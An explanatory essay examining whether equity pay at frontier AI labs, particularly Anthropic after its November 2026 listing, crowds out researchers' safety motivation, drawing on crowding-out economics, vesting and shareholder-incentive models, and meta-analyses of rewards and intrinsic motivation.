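# Do commercial incentives crowd out safety motivation among AI researchers?

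## What crowding out means and how it could apply to AI safety

Motivation crowding out occurs when an outside reward or penalty weakens a person's own motive for doing something. Psychologists and economists have researched it since the early 1970s, mostly far from technology companies, in studies of students solving puzzles, people giving blood and volunteers collecting for charity. The idea applies fairly directly to artificial intelligence. Many researchers at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, say the technology could end in catastrophe. Many of them also own shares in those companies, and the shares gain value when the technology sells fast.

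Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a clear case. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026) put staff holdings at roughly $44 million per employee. Management seems to have anticipated a problem. Three months before the listing, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that chief executive Dario Amodei had voiced concern about AI workers putting money over mission, and that Anthropic was asking job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero.

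### Interest, duty and pay

The standard definitions come from the psychologists Ryan and Deci (2000). In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, they define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity for its inherent satisfactions, and extrinsic motivation as doing it for some separable outcome. A researcher who studies how a neural network works internally because the puzzle is absorbing has an intrinsic motive. If a colleague does identical work in the hope of preventing a disaster, Ryan and Deci would class the motive as extrinsic, because preventing a disaster is a separable outcome. They would also class it as autonomous, because the colleague endorses the goal as their own.

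Dividing motivation only into intrinsic and extrinsic can group the wish to prevent a disaster with the wish for a bonus, so this section distinguishes three terms. Intrinsic motivation is doing a task because it is interesting or satisfying in itself. Ethical motivation is doing something because one thinks it right or wants to benefit others. An extrinsic incentive is a reward or penalty from outside the task, such as pay, shares or a fine.

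Researchers define the motives that pay might crowd out in different ways. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, use "social preferences" for altruism, ethical commitment, pleasure in helping and anything else that makes people help others more than self-interest would. Huffman and Bognanno (2018), in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*, use "non-monetary motives" because some economists take "intrinsic motivation" to mean only enjoyment of the task. The distinction matters because an experiment in which students lose interest in a puzzle after being paid for it is not by itself evidence that a well-paid researcher feels less duty towards the public. Interest in the work can also lead researchers away from safety, since making models more capable is fascinating too.

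Ethical motives affect the pay people will accept, so there is a motivation that could be crowded out. *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning* (Cassar and Meier, 2018) describes an experiment in which the economist Vanessa Burbano told some online workers about their employer's social responsibility programme. Those workers would accept 12% less pay on one marketplace and 44% less on another. Management consultants also took lower wages while working on projects for non-profits, although the tasks were the same as on commercial projects.

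### Caring, believing, working, speaking, leaving

Safety motivation is a researcher's willingness to give effort, attention, money or career prospects to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. People also use the term loosely for five things: caring whether AI causes serious harm, believing that there is a real risk of it, spending effort on reducing the risk, speaking up about it, and leaving an employer over it. The first two contribute to the willingness, and the other three are ways of acting on it, each of which involves a different sacrifice.

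Two Anthropic researchers who believed AI was dangerous said so publicly in September 2026, but only one left the company. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and adding that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

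Hubinger's staying does not imply a lack of concern. According to Stanciuc, Coxon says insiders carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. That reason does not depend on owning shares, though it is convenient for a shareholder to believe.

Coxon's exit is also hard to interpret. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still held shares in OpenAI. The prospect of the money did not keep him at Anthropic, but we cannot tell from one resignation how many colleagues with the same fear made the same calculation and stayed.

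### A model of effort

A small model makes the idea precise. A person chooses how much effort, e, to put into a task. Pay is y per unit of effort. The person's own motive, m, is what a unit of effort is worth to them for reasons other than pay, in the same units. Effort costs ce²/2, so each extra unit is more tiring than the last. Since the motive may depend on the pay, write it as m(y). The person maximises

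(y + m(y))e − ce²/2

Setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives y + m(y) = ce, and so

e = (y + m(y))/c

Economists have usually taken m as fixed, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call the separability assumption. One more unit of pay then adds 1/c to effort. If the motive moves with pay, one more unit adds (1 + m′(y))/c instead, where m′ is the change in motive per unit of pay. The 1 is the ordinary price effect and the m′ is the crowding effect, to use the terms of Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*. There are three cases of interest:

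- Partial crowding out: m′ lies between −1 and 0. Pay erodes the motive, but effort still rises.
- Full crowding out: m′ is below −1. The motive shrinks by more than the pay grows, and effort falls.
- Crowding in: m′ is above 0. Pay strengthens the motive, and effort rises by more than the price effect alone would give.

If c = 1 and the motive without pay is 10, effort is 10. Adding pay of 4 raises effort to 14 if the motive stays the same. If the motive drops to 8, effort is 12, which is partial crowding out. If it drops to 5, effort is 9, so the employer gets less effort than without pay. If it rises to 11, effort is 15.

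Bowles and Polanía-Reyes retell a real case that looks like full crowding out, recalled by the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked in the White House in the early 1950s. Staff used to carry Friday meetings over into Saturday without complaint. After the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, the Saturday meetings "virtually disappeared". The story is weak evidence because overtime pay also made Saturday meetings more expensive, which may have put off whoever called them.

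According to Frey and Jegen, an incentive's effect on the motive depends on how people perceive it. The motive weakens if the incentive feels controlling, because people lose some sense of acting by their own choice, but it can grow if the incentive feels supportive.

The mere presence of pay can also have an effect separate from its size. Suppose that any payment at all removes a fixed amount k from the starting motive m₀, and that each unit of pay removes a further b. For any positive y, effort is then

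e = (m₀ − k + (1 − b)y)/c

This exceeds the unpaid level, m₀/c, only when (1 − b)y is greater than k. If b is below 1, a small payment therefore lowers it below the unpaid level, and a large enough payment raises it above that level. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes discuss an experiment that fits this pattern well. People were much less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small payment than for nothing, but they were more willing for a moderate payment than for nothing.

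Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also use a second experiment to estimate the size of both effects. 192 German students could contribute to a common project, and a purely self-interested student would have given 25 units without a bonus. Without one, the students gave 37 on average. A low bonus for the top contributor made no significant difference. A high bonus raised contributions to 53, barely above the 50 expected from self-interest alone. They estimate that the mere presence of a bonus removed 21% of the students' original generosity, and that each further unit of bonus raised contributions by 0.31 units instead of 0.42. Those estimates come from a straight line through only two bonus levels, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

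### When the pay rewards something else

All of this assumes that the pay rewards the task in question. Now suppose that it rewards something else, say product work or the growth of the company, and that nothing rewards safety effort, s. The researcher's only return on safety effort is the motive itself. They maximise m(y)s − cs²/2, which gives

s = m(y)/c

Pay now affects safety effort only through the motive, so one more unit of pay changes that effort by m′(y)/c. The threshold at −1 no longer applies, and any negative m′ lowers safety effort because no direct payment offsets the weaker motive. In the numerical example, the motive fell from 10 to 8 while effort on the paid task rose from 10 to 12. The same fall in motive would cut effort on unpaid safety work from 10 to 8. Partial crowding out, which an employer can usually tolerate on the paid task, therefore reduces the amount of safety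 work done.

Crowding out could also go unnoticed, because high pay tends to raise output and an employer who watches output sees an improvement. Huffman and Bognanno addressed this problem by measuring performance after a bonus ended. They studied 39 workers who were paid $18 an hour to promote a payments app at a street festival, and offered 20 of them an extra $5 per sign-up for one hour only. Those 20 outperformed the others during that hour but had fallen behind them by the end of the day. A minority reported that the bonus had increased their motivation. The sample is small, but there was a similar pattern in a field experiment on charitable giving. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Meier (2020), in *Incentive-Based Interventions*, describe Swiss students who gave more while a donor subsidised their gifts but, once the subsidy ended, gave less than students who had never had one.

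The weakest step in applying the equation to a frontier lab is assuming that a reward for one activity reduces motivation for another. Crowding experiments nearly always pay people for the same activity whose motivation they then track. Company shares could plausibly erode the motivation for safety work even though they do not directly reward it, but this claim needs its own evidence.

Shares may also reward safety. If a fraction a of the pay depends on safety effort, then s = (ay + m(y))/c, and safety effort falls only when m′ is below −a. Anthropic's stated strategy is in effect a bet that a is positive. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". But a can also be negative. When safety work delays a release that would have raised the share price, a researcher who holds shares has a financial reason to do less of it, even if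 their own motivation hasn't changed.

One researcher's effort hardly shifts the share price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars, so shares are a poor match for y, which is a rate per unit of effort. The effect of simply having a large stake may matter more than that rate. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also report that, in experiments that measured people's values separately, crowding out was larger among those whose values were already stronger. If that carries over to AI safety, the researchers who care most about safety would lose the most motivation.

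### Six routes from money to less safety

The idea has two separate origins. In 1970 the social scientist Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood would harm the supply. He had little hard evidence, and the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow, reviewing his book, saw no reason why a higher price would not bring in more blood. Around the same time the psychologist Edward Deci found that students he had paid to solve puzzles showed less interest in them afterwards. The two literatures developed without reference to each other, as Frey and Jegen point out, until Bruno Frey combined them in the 1990s under the name "crowding out" and extended the idea to fines and regulations. Since then, researchers have mostly argued about how common the effect is. *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review that relies heavily on studies of blood donation, concludes that studies of actual behaviour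 mostly find that incentives work as intended, while the negative results come largely from surveys and laboratory studies.

Titmuss had in fact made two claims at once, that payment changes who gives and that it drives out people who gave for altruistic reasons. At an AI lab there are more possibilities. Money could weaken safety by at least six routes:

1. Lost interest: the work comes to feel like something one does for the pay, and curiosity about safety problems fades.
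2. Changed moral meaning: what used to feel like a duty starts to look like a business matter.
3. Diverted effort: the researcher cares as much as before but spends the day on whatever earns bonuses and promotion.
4. Altered beliefs: a financial stake tilts the researcher's reading of the evidence, and the risk looks smaller.
5. Selection: high pay changes who joins and who stays, without anyone changing their mind.
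6. The cost of dissent: the researcher cares and believes, but objecting or resigning would put shares or a career at risk.

Only lost interest and changed moral meaning are crowding out in the strict sense, because only they reduce m itself. Frey and Jegen reserve the theory for shifts in preferences, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes exclude incentives that backfire in other ways, such as by changing what people expect others to do. Diverted effort and penalties for dissent are ordinary price effects, which change what people do but not their motives. Selection changes the average motivation among an organization's researchers without changing any individual's.

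Altered beliefs are the hardest case to distinguish from crowding out. If we treat safety motivation as the product of how much a researcher cares about a harm and how likely they think it is, a financial stake that lowers the perceived likelihood reduces safety effort just as caring less would. Some theories of crowding out also involve beliefs, as Huffman and Bognanno note. A worker who is offered a bonus may infer that the task is unpleasant or of little social value. But that worker is inferring something about the job from the offer, whereas a shareholder who talks down the danger of AI is misjudging a fact about the world.

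All six can look the same from the outside, as less safety work or fewer objections, but they call for different remedies. For example, letting people keep their shares when they resign would lower the financial cost of dissent, though it would not help with a researcher who has come to think the risk is small.

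## How frontier labs pay researchers and what the pay rewards

Frontier labs pay high salaries, but most of their researchers' wealth comes from shares. Anthropic has advertised base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for senior ("staff") software engineers, according to Fore. At the listing price, the average employee's shares were worth 50 to 125 years of that salary. So money's effect on safety motivation probably depends a lot on how the shares work, including when employees can sell them and what moves their price.

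### From grant to sale

Companies grant shares in two main forms. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price the company sets on the day of the grant. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a free share once they have worked long enough. Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to the registration filing described in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At the listing price of $83, the average option was worth about $80.

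Employees earn their grants gradually. Suppose a researcher joins with a grant of 48,000 shares that vests monthly over four years, the usual period at American technology companies, with a six-month cliff. The first 6,000 shares vest together at the end of the sixth month, and another 1,000 vest each month after that. A researcher who resigns after four months gets no shares. One who resigns after two years keeps 24,000 shares and gives up the other 24,000, worth about $2 million at $83 a share. Jacob Coxon seems to have had a six-month cliff at Anthropic.

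A stock grant usually fixes the number of shares rather than their value, so employees who leave before their shares vest give up more money as the share price rises. If half of a grant is still unvested after two years and the share price has risen from $10 to $80 in that time, the unvested half has grown from $240,000 to $1.92 million. Companies also tend to make new grants to people they want to keep, so a valued employee nearly always has unvested shares.

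Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because there is no public market and the company usually controls who may buy. Some Anthropic employees sold part of their holdings privately to investors before the listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Such sales tend to be infrequent and limited in size, so employees can't sell most of their shares until the company lists.

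After a company lists, a lock-up normally stops employees from selling their shares for several months, so that they don't all sell at once and push the price down. Anthropic's lock-up was looser than most. Fore reported on the day of the listing that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock that day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Someone with $44 million in shares could therefore sell $4.4 million at once and $15.4 million after the earnings report, but would have to wait longer to sell the other $24.2 million.

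Anthropic also considered requiring rank-and-file staff to sell shares through preset trading plans, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Under these plans, employees decide in advance how many shares to sell and when. More typically, employees can sell during a window after each earnings report. The difference could matter for safety because a researcher may learn that a new model is dangerous long before the public finds out. US law already forbids trading on important inside information, and a preset plan removes most of the temptation to time a sale around bad news, but it does less to reduce the temptation to keep the news quiet until the sale has gone through.

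### Who holds what at Anthropic

The $44 million average comes from dividing an estimated $232 billion by roughly 5,300 employees. That total appears to exclude the founders. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* (Fore, 2026) describes the $44 million as the average for non-founder staff, and the other figures are consistent with that. The seven founders, who have pledged to give most of their shares away, held about $19.9 billion each at the listing price of $83 a share, or $139 billion together. Adding the $232 billion gives $371 billion at that price. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the sum is about $434 billion, close to the $433 billion Fore gives for employees and founders combined.

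The options and awards in the filing are worth about $235 billion at the listing price, after subtracting what employees must pay to exercise the options. This is nearly the same as the total from the employee estimate. Such filings normally count unvested awards, so employees would probably lose part of the average holding if they left now.

The average is also a mean, so a few very large holdings pull it up. The investment firm Hill estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 598 non-founders held at least $100 million. CNBC's count, which Fore also cites, was at least 400 early hires above $100 million. Since 2,800 is slightly more than half the workforce, the median holding was probably a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the mean. The other 2,500 employees, with no more than $10 million each, could have held at most $25 billion, or 11% of the total.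 Although these are modelled estimates rather than company records, the skew is hard to doubt.

Much of it must come from when people joined. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026), so more than four in five of the current staff joined after that. If their grants vest evenly over four years, none of them had earned half of their first grant by the listing.

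The share price has moved a great deal since. Within a week it fell below the listing price, closing at $81.91 on 24 November (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). It fell as low as $73.85 that week but recovered to close at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*), and it reached $123.18 on 3 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*). The value of the average holding therefore rose from about $39 million to about $65 million in less than two weeks. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, suggested that insider sales and expiring lock-ups could decide whether the recovery lasts.

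### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI is still private. It filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026, but its chief executive Sam Altman said in September that the company had delayed those plans, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Its staff therefore still depend on private sales to turn shares into cash. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Two months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was ending its vesting cliff for new employees, which it had already shortened to six months. The change probably helps with recruiting, and it also lets someone who joins and quickly becomes alarmed leave without losing all their equity.

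Researchers at Meta and at Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, receive shares in companies that listed long ago, so they can generally sell soon after the shares vest and put the money elsewhere. Those who keep the shares own part of a business that makes most of its money from advertising and would still be valuable if its AI work slowed down. If frontier AI accounted for a third of such a company's value, a delay that cut the value of the AI business by 10% would lower the share price by about 3%, compared with 10% at a company that does only AI. With holdings of equal size, a DeepMind researcher has a weaker financial reason to oppose the delay than a researcher at an AI-only company, but also less to lose financially from an AI scandal.

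The bidding for researchers became unusually public in the summer of 2025, when Meta was assembling a new AI group. Altman said in June that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a small number of people in senior roles had received offers of about that size and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. The New York Times later reported that Meta had doubled its offer to a 24-year-old researcher, bringing it to about $250 million over four years.

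Signing bonuses reward researchers for joining, and packages that pay out over four years reward them for staying, but neither depends directly on what they do about safety. The bidding also affects companies that would prefer not to take part. Fore reported that in its filing Anthropic called competition for staff "exceptionally intense", said that it had "escalated significantly in recent periods", and named Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its rivals. A lab that cut pay on its own because it was worried about motives would risk losing people to all of them.

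### What a shareholding rewards

A researcher with $40 million of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion owns 1/37,500 of it. A month of excellent work that adds $10 million to the company's value therefore earns them $267. A decision that adds 0.1%, or $1.5 billion, earns them $40,000, and few researchers ever make a decision that valuable. These amounts are small compared with a salary of several hundred thousand dollars. In daily work, then, the shares give researchers almost no reason to choose a product task over a safety task, and the prospect of promotion probably matters much more.

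Suppose the company delays a major model for safety reasons and its value falls by 10%. The same researcher loses $4 million, roughly five to eleven years of the base salary Anthropic advertises. A pause in training could have a similar effect, and so could a law that investors expect to slow the company's growth.

A fall of that size is plausible because Anthropic's valuation depends heavily on future growth. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. A valuation of $1.5 trillion was about 22 times that quarter's annualized revenue. Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford management professor, told Cameron that the valuation "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". Mowshowitz also estimates that the company has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, and it would presumably still have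 to pay for much of this during a delay. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if staff make safety decisions that reduce profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company.

The researcher loses the $4 million only if the delay happens, so the expected cost of supporting it depends on how likely their support is to change the outcome. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $4,000. For the head of an evaluation team whose verdict has a one in four chance of settling the matter, it is $1 million. Leaving aside any punishment from the employer, then, a junior researcher who thinks purely about money has little reason to keep quiet. The financial pressure is strongest on senior people, who tend to have both the largest holdings and the most say. But the junior researcher would still lose $4 million if the delay happened,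 which gives them a reason to hope it turns out to be unnecessary and could bias how they read the evidence.

Employees can also act as a group. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost its staff about $23 billion in total. Tallarita raised the possibility that employees and founders could join against the trust meant to protect the company's mission.

The effect of regulation on shareholders is less clear than that of a delay by one company. Anthropic's customers can go to a rival if it pauses alone, but it keeps its competitive position if a law slows every lab equally. Its shares might even rise if competitors find the law harder to comply with. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company unilaterally, but that the rest of its plan for slowing development has to apply across the industry. Applying the plan across the industry would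 also suit Anthropic's shareholders.

Anthropic's leaders say that money will not decide these questions. At the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe, and argued that a stronger financial position makes this easier. His argument has some merit, because a company with plenty of cash can survive a delay that a poorer one could not. But cash doesn't stop the share price from falling, and the share price determines what employees' holdings are worth.

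Anthropic's legal form leaves the same gap. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Serving the last two raises the value of an employee's shares only to the extent that investors come to value those goals.

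### What shareholders lose in a disaster

However, employees with large shareholdings should want their company to be careful, because a catastrophe would destroy the value of their shares and a serious scandal or lawsuit could greatly reduce it.

A simple calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose that releasing a model now makes the company worth V, while delaying it makes the company worth 0.9V and removes the danger completely. If the company releases now, there is a probability q of an accident that leaves the shares worthless. A shareholder who cares only about the average payoff, and who keeps all their shares, prefers to release when

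(1 − q)V > 0.9V

which means when q is below 10%. If the danger is greater than that, the shares are a reason to delay. So the protection is real, but it starts at a very high level of risk.

One reason is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts. Let D be the damage that the accident does to everyone else. Someone who counted those losses as well would release only when

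(1 − q)V − qD > 0.9V

or when q is below 0.1V/(V + D). If the company is worth $1.5 trillion and the damage is $15 trillion, the threshold is about 0.9%. At any risk between 0.9% and 10%, the shareholder expects to gain from a release that is bad for the world as a whole. Victims could sue, but they could not collect much more than the company's assets and insurance. The researcher with $40 million of shares loses at most $40 million, whether the accident does $1.5 trillion of damage or ten times as much.

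The protection gets weaker if employees plan to sell soon. Suppose the researcher sells 45% of the shares at the higher price that follows the release, before any accident. Only the remaining 55% is at risk, so the researcher prefers to release if 0.55q is below 0.1, meaning q is below about 18%. This assumes that the market has not already marked the shares down for the danger. Buyers who knew as much as the researcher would pay less, but the people who build a model often know more about its faults than investors do. Lock-ups help by keeping employees exposed to losses from an accident for longer, although they also prolong exposure to the cost of a delay.

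Many harms are also too widely spread to affect the share price. If a model helps thousands of fraudsters a little, the victims may never find out that it played a part and would struggle to prove it in court, so the company keeps the revenue without covering their losses.

Share prices are least informative about the worst case, in which AI kills everyone. An investor who had avoided Anthropic and bought government bonds would then be no better off than one who had bought the shares. Investors therefore have no financial reason to pay less for Anthropic because of that risk, even if they believe every warning in its prospectus. Its employees have the same reasons as anyone else to want to stay alive, but owning shares doesn't give them another one.

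## When pay reduces interest in the work itself

Psychologists have run well over a hundred experiments on whether rewards make people lose interest in a task. They typically pay people to do something enjoyable, then stop paying and see whether the people still want to do it. If pay has this effect at a frontier lab, researchers who took up safety problems out of curiosity might stop thinking about them unless they are rewarded for it.

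### Why a reward might spoil a task

Behaviourists dominated psychology when this research began, as Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico recount in *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019). They held that rewarding an action makes it more likely, so they had no reason to expect a reward to reduce anyone's interest in it. Two theories explain how a reward could do this.

According to overjustification theory, people work out their own motives partly as an outsider would, by looking at what they do and in what circumstances. Someone who solves puzzles for nothing will probably conclude that they like puzzles, while someone who gets a dollar per puzzle will put some of their effort down to the money. Once the money stops, the paid solver sees less reason to carry on than if they had never been paid.

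According to self-determination theory, which Edward Deci developed with Richard Ryan, a reward's effect depends on how it feels to the person receiving it. People have less sense of acting by their own choice when a reward feels like pressure, but they feel more competent when it recognizes a job well done.

On either theory, a reward can reduce interest in a task mainly when people expect it and have to do that task to get it. A surprise reward should do little harm because it can't have been the reason for doing the task. A payment that people receive whatever they work on should also do little harm.

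### Deci's puzzles and the free-choice measure

*Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (Deci, 1971) reports three small experiments, with 24, 24 and 8 students. In the best-known one, students spent three sessions with Soma, a puzzle made of blocks that fit together into many shapes. Deci paid one group for solving puzzles in the second session only, and never paid the other group. He measured interest by how long students played with the puzzle when they were free to do as they liked. In the third session, the paid group played for less time than the unpaid group. When he gave praise instead of money, interest rose.

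This free-choice measure is still standard. It records what people do rather than what they say, which makes it harder for them to please the experimenter. But time spent on a puzzle can fall for reasons other than boredom. Students who worked hard for the money may be tired or resent losing it. In *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, Calder (1975) listed methodological problems with Deci's experiments. The experiment with 8 students came closest to real work, since they wrote headlines for a student newspaper, but Huffman and Bognanno note that Deci measured only how fast they wrote, not how well.

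### The dispute over the average effect

In 1999, Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan combined 128 experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. They reported results as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Suppose unrewarded students spend an average of four minutes on a puzzle, with a standard deviation of two and a half minutes. A d of −0.40 means that rewarded students spend an average of three minutes. The two groups still overlap a lot. If we pick one student at random from each, the unrewarded student will have played longer only about 61% of the time.

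Rewards for taking part in a task had an effect of −0.40 on free-choice behaviour, compared with −0.36 for rewards for finishing and −0.28 for rewards for doing well. Self-determination theory can explain why the last effect is the smallest, since people also learn from a reward for doing well that they are good at the task. Praise had a positive effect of 0.33. The effects on self-reported interest were much smaller, at −0.15 for rewards for taking part and −0.17 for rewards for finishing. Tangible rewards tended to reduce motivation more in children than in college students.

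By contrast, a 1994 meta-analysis by Judy Cameron and David Pierce had found that the effect was minimal and mattered little for schools. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called that analysis seriously flawed, partly because it included dull tasks, where people have no interest to lose, and averaged together rewards that have opposite effects. Cameron and Pierce, now joined by Robert Eisenberger, replied that a reward for minimal or vaguely defined work makes a task seem trivial, while a reward for meeting a specific, high standard shows that the task is important and can increase interest.

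The disagreement was fairly narrow. In 2001 Cameron and Pierce also found that tangible rewards were harmful on interesting tasks when people expected them and the rewards depended little on how well people performed. But they did not accept that rewards for good performance were harmful.

Lehtivuori's newer meta-analysis, *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (2023), combined 142 randomised laboratory experiments and found some support for each side. Rewards reduced free-choice behaviour, with effects of −0.42 when given for taking part, −0.48 for finishing and −0.24 for performing well. The effect for finishing was more negative than in 1999, and the other two were close to the 1999 figures. But rewards for performing well slightly raised the interest that people reported, by 0.11. Free-choice behaviour is the more relevant measure for AI safety, because people can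 say a problem interests them without spending any time on it.

Lehtivuori also found no significant harm from rewards that did not depend on doing a specific task (d = 0.10) or that came unexpectedly (d = −0.04), as both theories imply. But all of these experiments come from published articles, so the averages are probably too large if researchers tend not to publish disappointing results.

### What happens while the pay continues

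The free-choice measure shows what people do after a reward ends, but employers mostly care about what people do while they are being paid. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, 1998) reports an experiment that tested this with 160 students at the University of Haifa. Every student received 60 shekels (about $17) for turning up and then had 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university admissions test. One group of 40 earned nothing more. The other three groups earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer (roughly 3, 29 or 86 US cents).

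| Pay per correct answer | Average score | Students scoring below 16 | Average without those students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 6 of 40 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 | 11 of 40 | 30.7 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 of 40 | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 of 40 | 34.1 |

A tiny payment produced worse scores than no payment, and a larger one produced better scores than either. Pairs of teenagers collecting for charity similarly raised less when they kept 1% of the money than when they kept nothing. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that any offer of money makes people see the situation as commercial and then judge whether the pay is good enough. The effort model produces the same pattern of results when any pay, however small, removes a fixed amount of motivation.

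People do not seem to expect this. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 other students that they would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer a partner gave, and let them choose whether to give the partner a tenth of it. Forty-six chose to pay. Given the average scores with and without pay, paying would have left them with about 21 shekels, compared with 28 without paying.

The evidence that small payments lower scores is weaker than the paper's fame suggests. The gap between students paid nothing and those paid 0.1 shekel has a p-value of 0.09, so a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eleven if the payment had no effect. Much of the gap comes from students who barely tried, and without them it is no longer significant. A re-analysis quoted by Decision Science News found that scores varied far more among students on the same pay than between pay levels. In a later, similar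 experiment, students got about 18 of 27 questions right whether they earned a euro per answer, a cent or nothing.

Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford combined 183 sets of results covering 212,468 people in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014). Intrinsic motivation predicted performance moderately to strongly, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.45, whether or not there were incentives. It predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, but incentives were better at predicting quantity.

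They also separated incentives that depend directly on performance, such as a sales commission, from those that depend on it more loosely, such as a salary. Intrinsic motivation mattered less to performance under direct incentives. They liken this to crowding out, but it doesn't show that anyone lost interest. A strong commission may get bored people to work as hard as keen ones. Interest would then explain less of the difference in output, even if nobody had lost any.

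Kim, Gerhart and Fang (2022), in *Do Financial Incentives Help or Harm Performance in Interesting Tasks?*, found that incentives raised performance by 0.58 standard deviations on interesting tasks and 0.52 on uninteresting ones. If pay greatly reduced effort on enjoyable tasks while it was offered, the gain should have been smaller on the interesting ones. An earlier, widely cited meta-analysis had put the effect on interesting tasks at −0.13. Kim, Gerhart and Fang also found a smaller gain for quality, especially on interesting tasks. That finding is not settled, since Garbers and Konradt (2014), in *The effect of financial incentives on performance*, found larger gains for quality than for quantity.

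### The case for doubting both sides

When researchers are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, the average published result is too high. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for this publication bias in economics. They collected 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies and converted them to partial correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show how closely pay and performance move together when other factors are held fixed. The average was 0.046 before correction and about 0.02 after. Using one method, they estimated that statistically significant positive results were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

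A correlation of 0.02 means that incentives account for less than 0.1% of the variation in performance. After allowing for differences between studies, Cala and colleagues found an effect distinguishable from zero only in laboratory experiments, and it was small (0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.14). Kim and colleagues' figure of 0.58 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, four times the laboratory estimate. According to Cala and colleagues, none of the psychology meta-analyses corrected for publication bias, and this could explain part of the gap.

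This result is awkward for economists who expect pay to raise effort, but it does not support crowding out either. In the effort model, pay has no effect on performance if each extra unit of pay removes one unit of motive, which would be crowding out on a large scale, or if people respond little to the sums on offer. The uncorrected averages favour the second explanation. Unappealing tasks should leave little motive to crowd out, yet incentives did slightly better on appealing tasks (0.069) than on unappealing ones (0.025). Cala and colleagues measured performance rather than interest, so their results cannot refute Deci's directly. Also, only 147 of their estimates concern performance at work, and in May 2026 the catalogue entry for the paper still listed only working-paper versions.

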